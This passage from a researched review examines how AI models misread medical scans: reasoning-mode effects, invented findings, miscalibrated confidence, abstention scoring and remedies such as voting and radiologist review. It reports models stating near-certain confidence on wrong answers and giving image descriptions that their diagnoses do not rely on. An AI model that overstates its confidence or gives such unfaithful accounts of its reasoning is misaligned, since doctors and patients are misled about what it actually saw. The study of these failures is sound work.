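| Grok 4 | 47.4% | 49.5% | +2.1 points | 0.756 |

ChatGPT-5 named about 33 more structures correctly in thinking mode than in normal mode. The gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 were small enough to be due to chance. Both models normally reason before answering, so their "normal" mode may have included reasoning too. If so, the study provides little evidence about how reasoning affects either of them.

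ChatGPT-5's gain is the best evidence here that reasoning can reduce anatomical errors on medical images, but the p-value makes that evidence look stronger than it is. The statistical test treated the 196 structures as independent observations, but they came from only 30 radiographs, and a model that starts naming the bones of a wrist in the wrong order can get several wrong at once. The two modes also had separate prompts, so the wording may explain part of the gain.

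Some errors resemble those that come from expectations in text. For the wrist, models sometimes listed the bones in textbook order instead of naming the numbered ones. Sivri and colleagues estimate that thinking mode reduced this error by about 40% in ChatGPT-5, but the estimate rests on very few answers because such errors affected only about 4 of the 24 hand and wrist questions. Models also tended to name the frontal bone when the number marked the sinus inside it.

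Thinking mode made ChatGPT-5 less consistent. When the researchers repeated the test two weeks later, the model's agreement with its earlier answers was 0.70 in normal mode and 0.54 in thinking mode, where 1 is perfect agreement. The test covered only part of the location problem, because the researchers had already marked each structure and the models did not have to find an abnormality and say where it was. It also did not count invented disease.

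Comparing a reasoning model with a different, non-reasoning model is less informative because the two also differ in other ways. *Performance comparison of cutting edge large language models* used 106 questions from a radiology in-training exam, some with images and some without. The reasoning models o1 and o3 scored 71.7% and 68.9%, while GPT-4o, which answers directly, scored 69.8%. The highest and lowest scores differ by only three questions.

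Writing out a description of the images can even make results worse, as it did in Yao and colleagues' test when the models wrote their own summary of the findings before choosing a diagnosis.

### Why reasoning helps more with text

Reasoning has worked better on medical tasks that don't involve images. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) tested 11 models on seven medical tasks. Step-by-step prompting, which can be as simple as adding "Let's think step by step" to the question, significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons. It also raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 87.6% to over 97%.

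The paper counts as a hallucination any statement that is factually wrong, illogical or unsupported by medical evidence, if it could affect a clinical decision. The tests it describes come largely from Med-HALT, a text benchmark whose tasks include recognising nonsensical medical questions, noticing when every answer option is wrong, and recalling the titles of research papers. Errors on these tasks are quite different from an invented lung nodule. A model can check a text answer against the question or its own knowledge, but to check a description of a scan it has to rely on the same visual tokens that may have caused the original error.

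Doctors attributed 64% to 72% of the remaining hallucinations to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events. Yao and colleagues' analysis of faulty steps showed that errors in reading the image make up a much larger share in image tasks. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 wrong answers by 24 models on general visual tasks and attributed 53% to perception, 41% to wrong guesses about things not directly visible (such as a person's intention), and 5% to abstract reasoning.

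In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues also found that extra reasoning helped models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic far less with questions about visual perception than with those about text and symbols. Their test has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Across all 18 models, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

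The 73% partly reflects the choice of questions, because Kelly and colleagues used only questions that at least one model had failed. Their result on extra reasoning is more useful here because it shows that the small benefit for visual questions persisted in the second half of 2026, though not with medical scans.

An experiment in *See, Think, Use* (2026) separated perception failures from reasoning failures. Step-by-step reasoning was the setting that helped on maths problems that a model could not solve even when a person had written out the contents of the diagram, since the model already had the information and needed to work out the answer. When Qwen had failed to perceive objects in photographs correctly, step-by-step reasoning lowered its accuracy on questions about them even further.

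The effect also depends on the visual task. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), thinking mode lowered the average accuracy of 12 open models from 29.2% to 20.2% on questions about volume, and from 55.8% to 48.4% on questions about visible floors. The standard limit on reasoning was 1,024 tokens, which may have been too few for some problems.

*VisRes Bench* (2025) found the opposite on its visual puzzles. Thinking mode improved every model at all three levels of difficulty, and the improvement was clear in several open models that had scored close to chance without it. But GPT-5 did only slightly better at high effort than at low effort. Some reasoning may therefore be much better than none, with little further benefit from more, which could explain why the two GPT-5 results in radiology differ. Sivri and colleagues compared a normal mode with a thinking mode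 and found a large gain, while RadLE compared a little reasoning with a lot and found almost none.

### How reasoning can add findings

A model that reasons about a scan has to put what it sees into words. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) describes how a subtle or ambiguous finding may then become a vague or incorrect phrase, and how the model may pay more attention to its own words and less to the visual tokens as the text grows. A model that answers directly skips this step, but it may still guess based on what scans usually show.

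Suppose a model misreads a faint shadow at the base of the lung as a "possible effusion". If it later treats the effusion as established, it may add heart failure to explain the fluid, and then an enlarged heart to support the heart failure. Each step is medically sensible, but both added findings depend on the original misreading.

*Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) tested whether errors in the reasoning carry over to the answer by measuring how often models mentioned objects that were not in the image in each. The correlation between the two rates was above 0.96. Within the reasoning, invented objects were about five times as common in passages where the model moved from one association to another as they were elsewhere.

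The paper concludes that hallucinations start in the reasoning and spread to the answer. The correlation alone does not prove this, because a hard image could cause hallucinations in both. Similarly, *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that the length of a model's reasoning predicted hallucinations with an AUC of 0.78 (0.5 is chance level), but difficult questions may produce both longer reasoning and more errors.

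*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared thinking versions of models with instruct versions, which answer more directly. The table shows the paper's rates for three kinds of failure on visual puzzles (VisPuzz), maths questions with figures (MathVista) and college-level questions (MMMU).

| Failure and version | VisPuzz | MathVista | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual hallucination, thinking | 37.1% | 14.8% | 20.8% |
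| Visual hallucination, instruct | 24.1% | 11.2% | 17.9% |
| Visual neglect, thinking | 55.3% | 20.0% | 30.6% |
| Visual neglect, instruct | 57.0% | 36.6% | 43.5% |
| Language bias, thinking | 11.4% | 8.5% | 15.8% |
| Language bias, instruct | 5.3% | 14.0% | 26.2% |

The thinking versions hallucinated more on all three tests but neglected visual evidence less often. On MathVista and MMMU, they also showed less language bias, the tendency to answer from the text instead of the image. Reasoning may lead a model to use the image more but also to describe things that are not there, though the thinking versions may have hallucinated more partly because they wrote more. The share of correct answers alone would not show both changes.

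*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined whether the descriptions of medical images in a model's reasoning were connected to its answer. The models made new claims about what an image showed in 68% to 74% of their replies. One model had been trained on images with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. In 60.9% of its replies with such claims, the answer stayed the same when the image changed.

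The paper suggests that these models learned the vocabulary of image reading from written examples, and that rewarding correct answers did not teach them to connect that vocabulary to the image. An unchanged answer does not prove that a model ignored the image, and some of the descriptions may have been accurate. But this model's diagnosis often did not depend on the scan, even though a doctor reading its detailed description would probably assume that it did.

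Reasoning in a fixed order may work better. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* describes a method called chain-of-medical-thought, which asks a model about the type of scan, the organs, their size and the location of any abnormality before it writes a report. Each question includes the earlier answers. According to the paper, this reduced the most serious hallucinations in radiology reports by 38% compared with ordinary report writing. An early mistake would still affect later answers, but the fixed order gives the model less freedom to move from one association to the next.

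### Newer models

The evidence that newer models have improved is stronger than the evidence that reasoning caused the improvement. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reports a November 2025 test of Gemini 3 Pro on the same 50 RadLE cases with the same prompt. The model scored 51% through Google's website and averaged 57% through the API with high reasoning effort. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also used reasoning, had scored 29% three months earlier.

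This looks like a real improvement in reading images. Unlike the Japanese board exam, which o3 could mostly answer without the images, RadLE gives a model no history or answer options to guess from. The cases were also private, so Gemini probably hadn't learned the answers in training.

The rise from 51% to 57% is weak evidence that more reasoning helped. The website score came from a single run that earned 25.5 points out of 50. The three API runs earned 29.5, 26 and 30, so the lowest was only half a point above the website run. The switch from the website to the API could also have affected the scores.

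The comparison with trainees is also uncertain. Gemini 3 Pro beat the published trainee score of 45% both on the website and through the API. But the trainees' results by type of scan imply that they scored 56%, which would put Gemini behind them on the website and about level through the API. Gemini scored far below the board-certified radiologists in both settings, although The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that it came close to them in raw accuracy on the larger RadLE 2.0.

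Datta and colleagues describe one case in which locating the anatomy more accurately seems to have mattered. In a patient with appendicitis, GPT-5 had not reliably identified the appendix and alternated between intussusception and Crohn's disease. Gemini 3 Pro correctly placed the appendix in the right lower abdomen, near the start of the large bowel, described its swollen wall and diagnosed appendicitis. The researchers noticed similar improvements in a few other cases but did not count wrong locations for either model.

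Other tests suggest that models are improving at location, but not equally on every task. In Chen and colleagues' box-drawing test, GPT-5.5 avoided the left-right errors that GPT-5.1 made. But GPT-5.4, released between them, sometimes changed which side it reported a brain tumour on when Khoramfar and colleagues reversed the slices.

*HumanSightBench* (November 2026) tested general visual perception. GPT-6 Astra had the best score outright on 11 of the 21 abilities tested. However, the models as a group averaged only 39.2% on questions about relative orientation and switching between viewpoints, even with three attempts at each question. Converting the left of a picture into the patient's left requires a similar skill. The average includes weaker open models, so it understates what the best ones can do.

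Both errors still occur in recent models. In a July 2026 test by Fettahoğlu and colleagues, the Thinking variant of GPT-5.6 Sol reported disease on 19 of 34 normal ultrasound images, which is the most direct evidence of fabrication with reasoning. In *HalluCXR*, GPT-5.1 invented abnormalities in more than half of its replies about normal chest X-rays. Neither test compared the model with a non-reasoning version of itself, so the results do not show whether reasoning made the errors more or less common.

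To find out whether reasoning reduces these errors, researchers would have to run one current model on the same normal and abnormal scans with reasoning on and off. Radiologists who did not know which setting was used would then have to count invented and misplaced findings separately. The study would also need more than 34 normal images. If reasoning cut the rate of invented disease from 56% to 40%, a study using different images for each setting would need about 150 normal images per setting to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

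## Confidence, abstention and tested remedies

Doctors seldom have time to check every statement in an AI report, so it matters whether the model marks the doubtful ones. Suppose a batch of reports contains 100 findings, 10 of them invented, and a doctor can recheck 20 against the images. If the model marks 20 findings as uncertain and 8 of the invented ones are among them, the doctor can catch those 8. If the model states every finding with the same confidence, the doctor has to pick 20 at random and will find 2 invented ones on average.

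The confidence a model states is often no useful guide to whether its answer is correct. Every prompt in *HalluCXR* asked the model to state its confidence from 0% to 100%. Qwen2-VL stated 100% in 89% of its replies, and 73.6% of those replies contained an error. The study also measured expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, where 0 is a perfect match. GPT-5.1 scored 0.41 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.11, the best of the five models with enough data. An inaccurate model can also score low if it states low confidence. Despite its low score, Gemini 3 Flash invented disease in most of its replies about normal films.

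### RadLE 2.0

The Ashoka University team designed RadLE 2.0, the second version of its radiology exam, around this problem. According to The Decoder, the exam tested 16 models on 200 cases and compared them with a panel of radiologists. The models rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4 and were allowed to answer "I don't know". A correct high-confidence answer earned full points, a wrong one lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero.

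The radiologists scored 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy of the models, close to that of the radiologists. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 did best on a third index, which measures how well a model identifies the cases it should pass to a human. Several models would have scored much higher if they had abstained more often. Open-weight and medical models in particular answered nearly every case and were often wrong.

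Models that behave very differently can get the same score, such as 758. The maximum is 2,000 points for 200 cases, or 10 points per case. The table shows two invented models that give all their answers at full confidence.

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Points | Share of answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 138 | 62 | 0 | 760 | 69% |
| Model B | 86 | 10 | 104 | 760 | 90% |

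Model B makes far fewer errors, but it diagnoses 52 fewer patients correctly. It would be the safer choice in a hospital where a radiologist reads every case it hands over, but it would be of little use to a patient who has only the chatbot. A lower hallucination rate can therefore mean that a model reads images better or only that it answers less often. The Decoder reports, for example, that Meta nearly halved Muse Spark 1.1's hallucination rate because the model now refuses to answer more often.

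RadLE 2.0 grades diagnoses, so its scores don't measure how many findings the models invented. The scores also don't cover the newer models that Anthropic and OpenAI have released since the test.

### When it pays to answer

If a right answer gains v points and a wrong one loses v, a model with probability p of being right can expect

p·v − (1 − p)·v = v·(2p − 1)

points from answering. This is above zero, the score for "I don't know", only when p is greater than 50%. At 70% the model gains 0.4v on average, and at 20%, the chance of guessing one of five options, it loses 0.6v.

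This rule reverses the result of the earlier example, in which a model that guessed on 40 of 100 questions scored 68 and one that abstained on them scored 60. A wrong answer now loses as many points as a right answer gains, so the first model's 32 wrong answers lower its score to 36, while the second still scores 60.

If a wrong answer loses c times as many points as a right one gains, answering gains points on average only when p, the probability of being right, is above c/(1 + c). When c is 3, this threshold is 75%. A hospital might reasonably set different values of c for an invented rib fracture and an invented brain haemorrhage.

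If gains and losses are also equal at the middle confidence levels, the expected score is proportional to the points at stake, so a model that is 55% sure does best by claiming full confidence. Such a rule rewards models for knowing when to answer but not for reporting how sure they are. The Brier score avoids this with a penalty of (c − y)², where c is now the stated confidence as a fraction and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected penalty is lowest when c equals the true probability of being right.

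### Asking the same model again

Agreement between repeated answers is another measure of confidence. Han, Shin and colleagues, in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (June 2026), compared it with the confidence ratings that models generate for their own answers. They used 94 multiple-choice quiz cases from the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine, all with ultrasound images and some also with CT, MRI or other images. Four models each answered every case 20 times, with a confidence rating from 0% to 100% each time.

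The researchers also combined the two measures. For each answer option, they multiplied the share of the 20 replies that chose it by the average confidence in those replies, and took the highest result as the combined score. If 12 replies chose option A with an average confidence of 80%, and 8 chose B with 90%, A would score 48 and B would score 36, so the combined score would be 48.

The last three columns of the table show how well each measure separated right answers from wrong ones, as AUC (0.5 is chance level).

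| Model | First answer right | First stated confidence | Share of replies that agree | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74% | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 49% | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

The combined score was the best measure for three of the four models, and the only one that did significantly better than chance for GPT-4o. For Claude, the confidence stated in the first reply did slightly better. Most of these differences are too small to mean much with 94 cases, except for Gemini 3 Pro. It was the most accurate model, but its stated confidence was almost useless. The 95% confidence interval was 0.44 to 0.63 for its first stated confidence, compared with 0.73 to 0.92 for its combined score.

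The combined score was also better calibrated than the first stated confidence. Calibration error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 for GPT-5 and from 0.34 to 0.19 for Claude. Part of this improvement comes from the arithmetic. Multiplying two fractions never gives a result larger than either one, so the method automatically lowers an overconfident model's scores.

Repetition takes 20 model calls per case instead of one, and the reasoning models were already the slowest and used the most tokens. Fewer repetitions may be enough, since the replies were about as consistent after 5 as after 20. Choosing the most common answer raised Claude's score from 46 to 52 of the 94 cases, but the other three models did not improve significantly.

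Repeating a question can expose a guess, because guesses tend to vary, but not a mistake that the model makes every time. A model that always mistakes the same normal shadow for fluid will give the same wrong answer 20 times out of 20. Han and colleagues also graded only the choice among five diagnoses, so it remains unclear how well agreement between answers would detect invented findings in a written report.

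### Letting several models vote

Comparing several models may reveal a mistake that one model makes consistently, if the others don't share it. The mitigation experiment in *HalluCXR* tested this by combining its six models' readings of the chest films. The simplest rule accepted any of the 12 abnormalities reported by at least a set number of models. When one model was enough, the fabrication rate (the share of absent findings reported) was 32.9% and the omission rate (the share of real findings missed) was 12.4%. Requiring three models cut the fabrication rate to 5.4% but raised the omission rate to 53.0%.

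Two other rules weighted the votes, one by how well calibrated each model's stated confidence was, and the other by each model's record on each type of finding. The second rule was learned from part of the data and tested on the rest. The table converts the published rates into numbers per 100 films, which in this collection had about 161 real findings. The last row, added for comparison, shows a system that calls every film normal.

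| Rule for accepting a finding | Invented findings | Missed findings |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 6 models | 342 | 20 |
| At least 2 | 155 | 48 |
| At least 3 | 56 | 86 |
| At least 4 | 8 | 117 |
| Weighted by calibration | 103 | 58 |
| Weighted by record on each finding | 52 | 84 |
| Call every film normal | 0 | 161 |

Wang and Li prefer the calibration weights for screening because this weighted vote had the best overall balance of correct and missed findings (an F1 of 0.563). Yet it makes about 161 errors per 100 films, as many as calling every film normal. It is still more useful, because it finds 103 real abnormalities and calling every film normal finds none, but a radiologist would have to separate those 103 from an equal number of false findings.

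The paper's headline figure is an 84.8% reduction in fabrication, from the voting rule that uses each model's record. The reduction is measured against the pool of everything that any of the six models reported, which contains at least as many fabrications as any one model produced. A hospital that replaced a single model with the vote would see a smaller reduction, but the study doesn't give single-model rates on the same measure.

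Wang and Li also estimate that a system that always picked the right model for each finding would achieve an F1 of 99.9%. This is inconsistent with their own results, because all six models missed the same 12.4% of real findings, so no way of choosing among them could raise the F1 above about 93%.

Running six models costs about six times as much as running one. A group of three (BiomedCLIP, Gemini 3 Flash and InternVL2) did almost as well as all six at half the cost. The models voted only on whether a finding was present, so the experiment doesn't show whether voting would correct a wrong side or lobe.

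### Narrower questions and shorter replies

*HalluCXR* describes yes-or-no questions as the defence that needs the fewest resources. Asking about one finding instead of all of them lowered the share of faulty replies by 18 to 75 percentage points in the five models that write text. Most of that drop occurs because a reply about a single finding contains fewer claims that could be wrong. The answers were often poor. Qwen2-VL, for instance, tended to answer "no" and confirmed only 20.8% of the findings that were present. A doctor also has to know which question to ask, and an abnormality that nobody asks about goes unreported.

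A long reply can be a sign of error. Faulty replies averaged 1,297 characters, compared with 402 for clean ones. Flagging replies longer than 745 characters caught 68.7% of the faulty replies and 10.7% of the clean ones, with almost no extra computation. But about 72% of all replies were faulty, so nearly half of the replies below the cut-off would still contain an error.

Much of the signal from reply length also came from the type of question, because requests for a differential diagnosis produced longer and worse replies. Among replies to the request for all findings, length predicted errors with an AUC of only 0.65, and among yes-or-no answers it did not predict them (AUC 0.45). A length check removes no errors and only helps a reviewer decide what to read first. If developers responded by shortening replies, omissions might rise.

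### Drawing a box around every finding

Some report-writing models, including Microsoft's MAIRA-2, can mark each finding with a box on the image. The box gives the reader a small area to check, though the model can still invent a nodule. Software can also catch some location errors by comparing the text with the box's position, for example when a report mentions the left lung but the box is on the right one. Boxes don't help with omissions, because a finding that the model never mentions has no box.

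There is little evidence that boxes reduce fabrication. MAIRA-2 had the highest hallucination rate of the five report writers in the Seoul emergency study, but the study didn't compare the same model with and without boxes, so it can't show what effect the boxes had.

Developers could go further and delete any finding that the model fails to locate accurately. With current general-purpose models, this would remove many true findings, because even GPT-5.5 seldom drew an accurate box in Chen and colleagues' test. It did worst on small targets, so the rule would tend to delete small nodules and fractures, which a busy reader is also most likely to overlook.

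### Checking a draft with a second system

A separate program can read the same image and compare its findings with the draft report. Similarly, *RadRef* (2026) lists findings from the image, weights them by clinical importance and scores a report against the list, without needing a radiologist's report for comparison. It looks for both invented and omitted findings. Earlier image-based checkers could catch only invented ones, because they examined only the findings stated in the report.

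*RadRef* is a method for grading reports. Its validation compares its scores with radiologists' error counts, but doesn't measure how many errors the method would remove from drafts. FactCheXcker, which *HalluCXR* describes as a correction step for finished chest X-ray reports, deals only with invented measurements.

The Seoul figures give a rough idea of what a detector check could do. Suppose a hospital used MedGemma to draft reports and kept a lung opacity only if AIRead also reported it. If the two systems made errors independently, their rates would multiply. False opacities would fall from 52.5% to 15% of patients without an opacity (0.525 × 0.294), but the share of real opacities reported would also fall, from 76.7% to 60% (0.767 × 0.778). Those rates are almost the same as the hospital radiologists' rates in that study.

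The errors are unlikely to be independent, because the same poor film or confusing shadow can mislead both systems. Across the six models in *HalluCXR*, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.11 to 0.82. In the worst case, MedGemma would make the same mistake on every film that AIRead got wrong, and the rate of false opacities would fall only to 29%.

Used this way, the detector can only delete findings, so it can't reduce omissions. It could do so if it also suggested findings missing from the draft, but it would then add some hallucinated findings.

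### Review by a radiologist

Human review is the remedy with the best direct evidence, although most of that evidence comes from a different kind of AI. Alshahrani and Behzad cite studies of software that marked possible lung nodules on chest films. Review by radiologists lowered the false-positive rates from 5.8%–27.6% for the software alone to 2.4%–12.6%, and also reduced the number of missed nodules. In one of the studies, from 2021, using the software improved sensitivity by 12% for junior radiologists and 9% for senior ones.

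A radiologist can quickly confirm or dismiss a mark on an image, but checking a written report takes longer, especially one as wordy as MedGemma's. Omissions also take more work to catch than invented findings. To reject an invented effusion, a radiologist needs to look only at the base of one lung, but finding an omission means reading the whole film, which uses up most of the time the draft was supposed to save.

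Radiologists are still more accurate than AI in most direct comparisons. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), three board-certified radiologists outperformed every system tested on a balanced set of questions. But radiologists can be overconfident too. In *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success* (2026), the Israeli news site ynet reports on a study by the University of Haifa, the Technion and Rambam hospital. On difficult X-rays, participating professionals were right only about 37% of the time but remained very confident. A reviewer this overconfident might approve an invented finding or delete a real one.

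Regular use of AI may also weaken the skills that review depends on. The Decoder cites a Polish observational study of colonoscopy, in which doctors who had become used to AI assistance found precancerous growths in 22.4% of examinations done without it, down from 28.4%. Colonoscopy is a different task from reading scans, and an observational study can't rule out other reasons for the decline.
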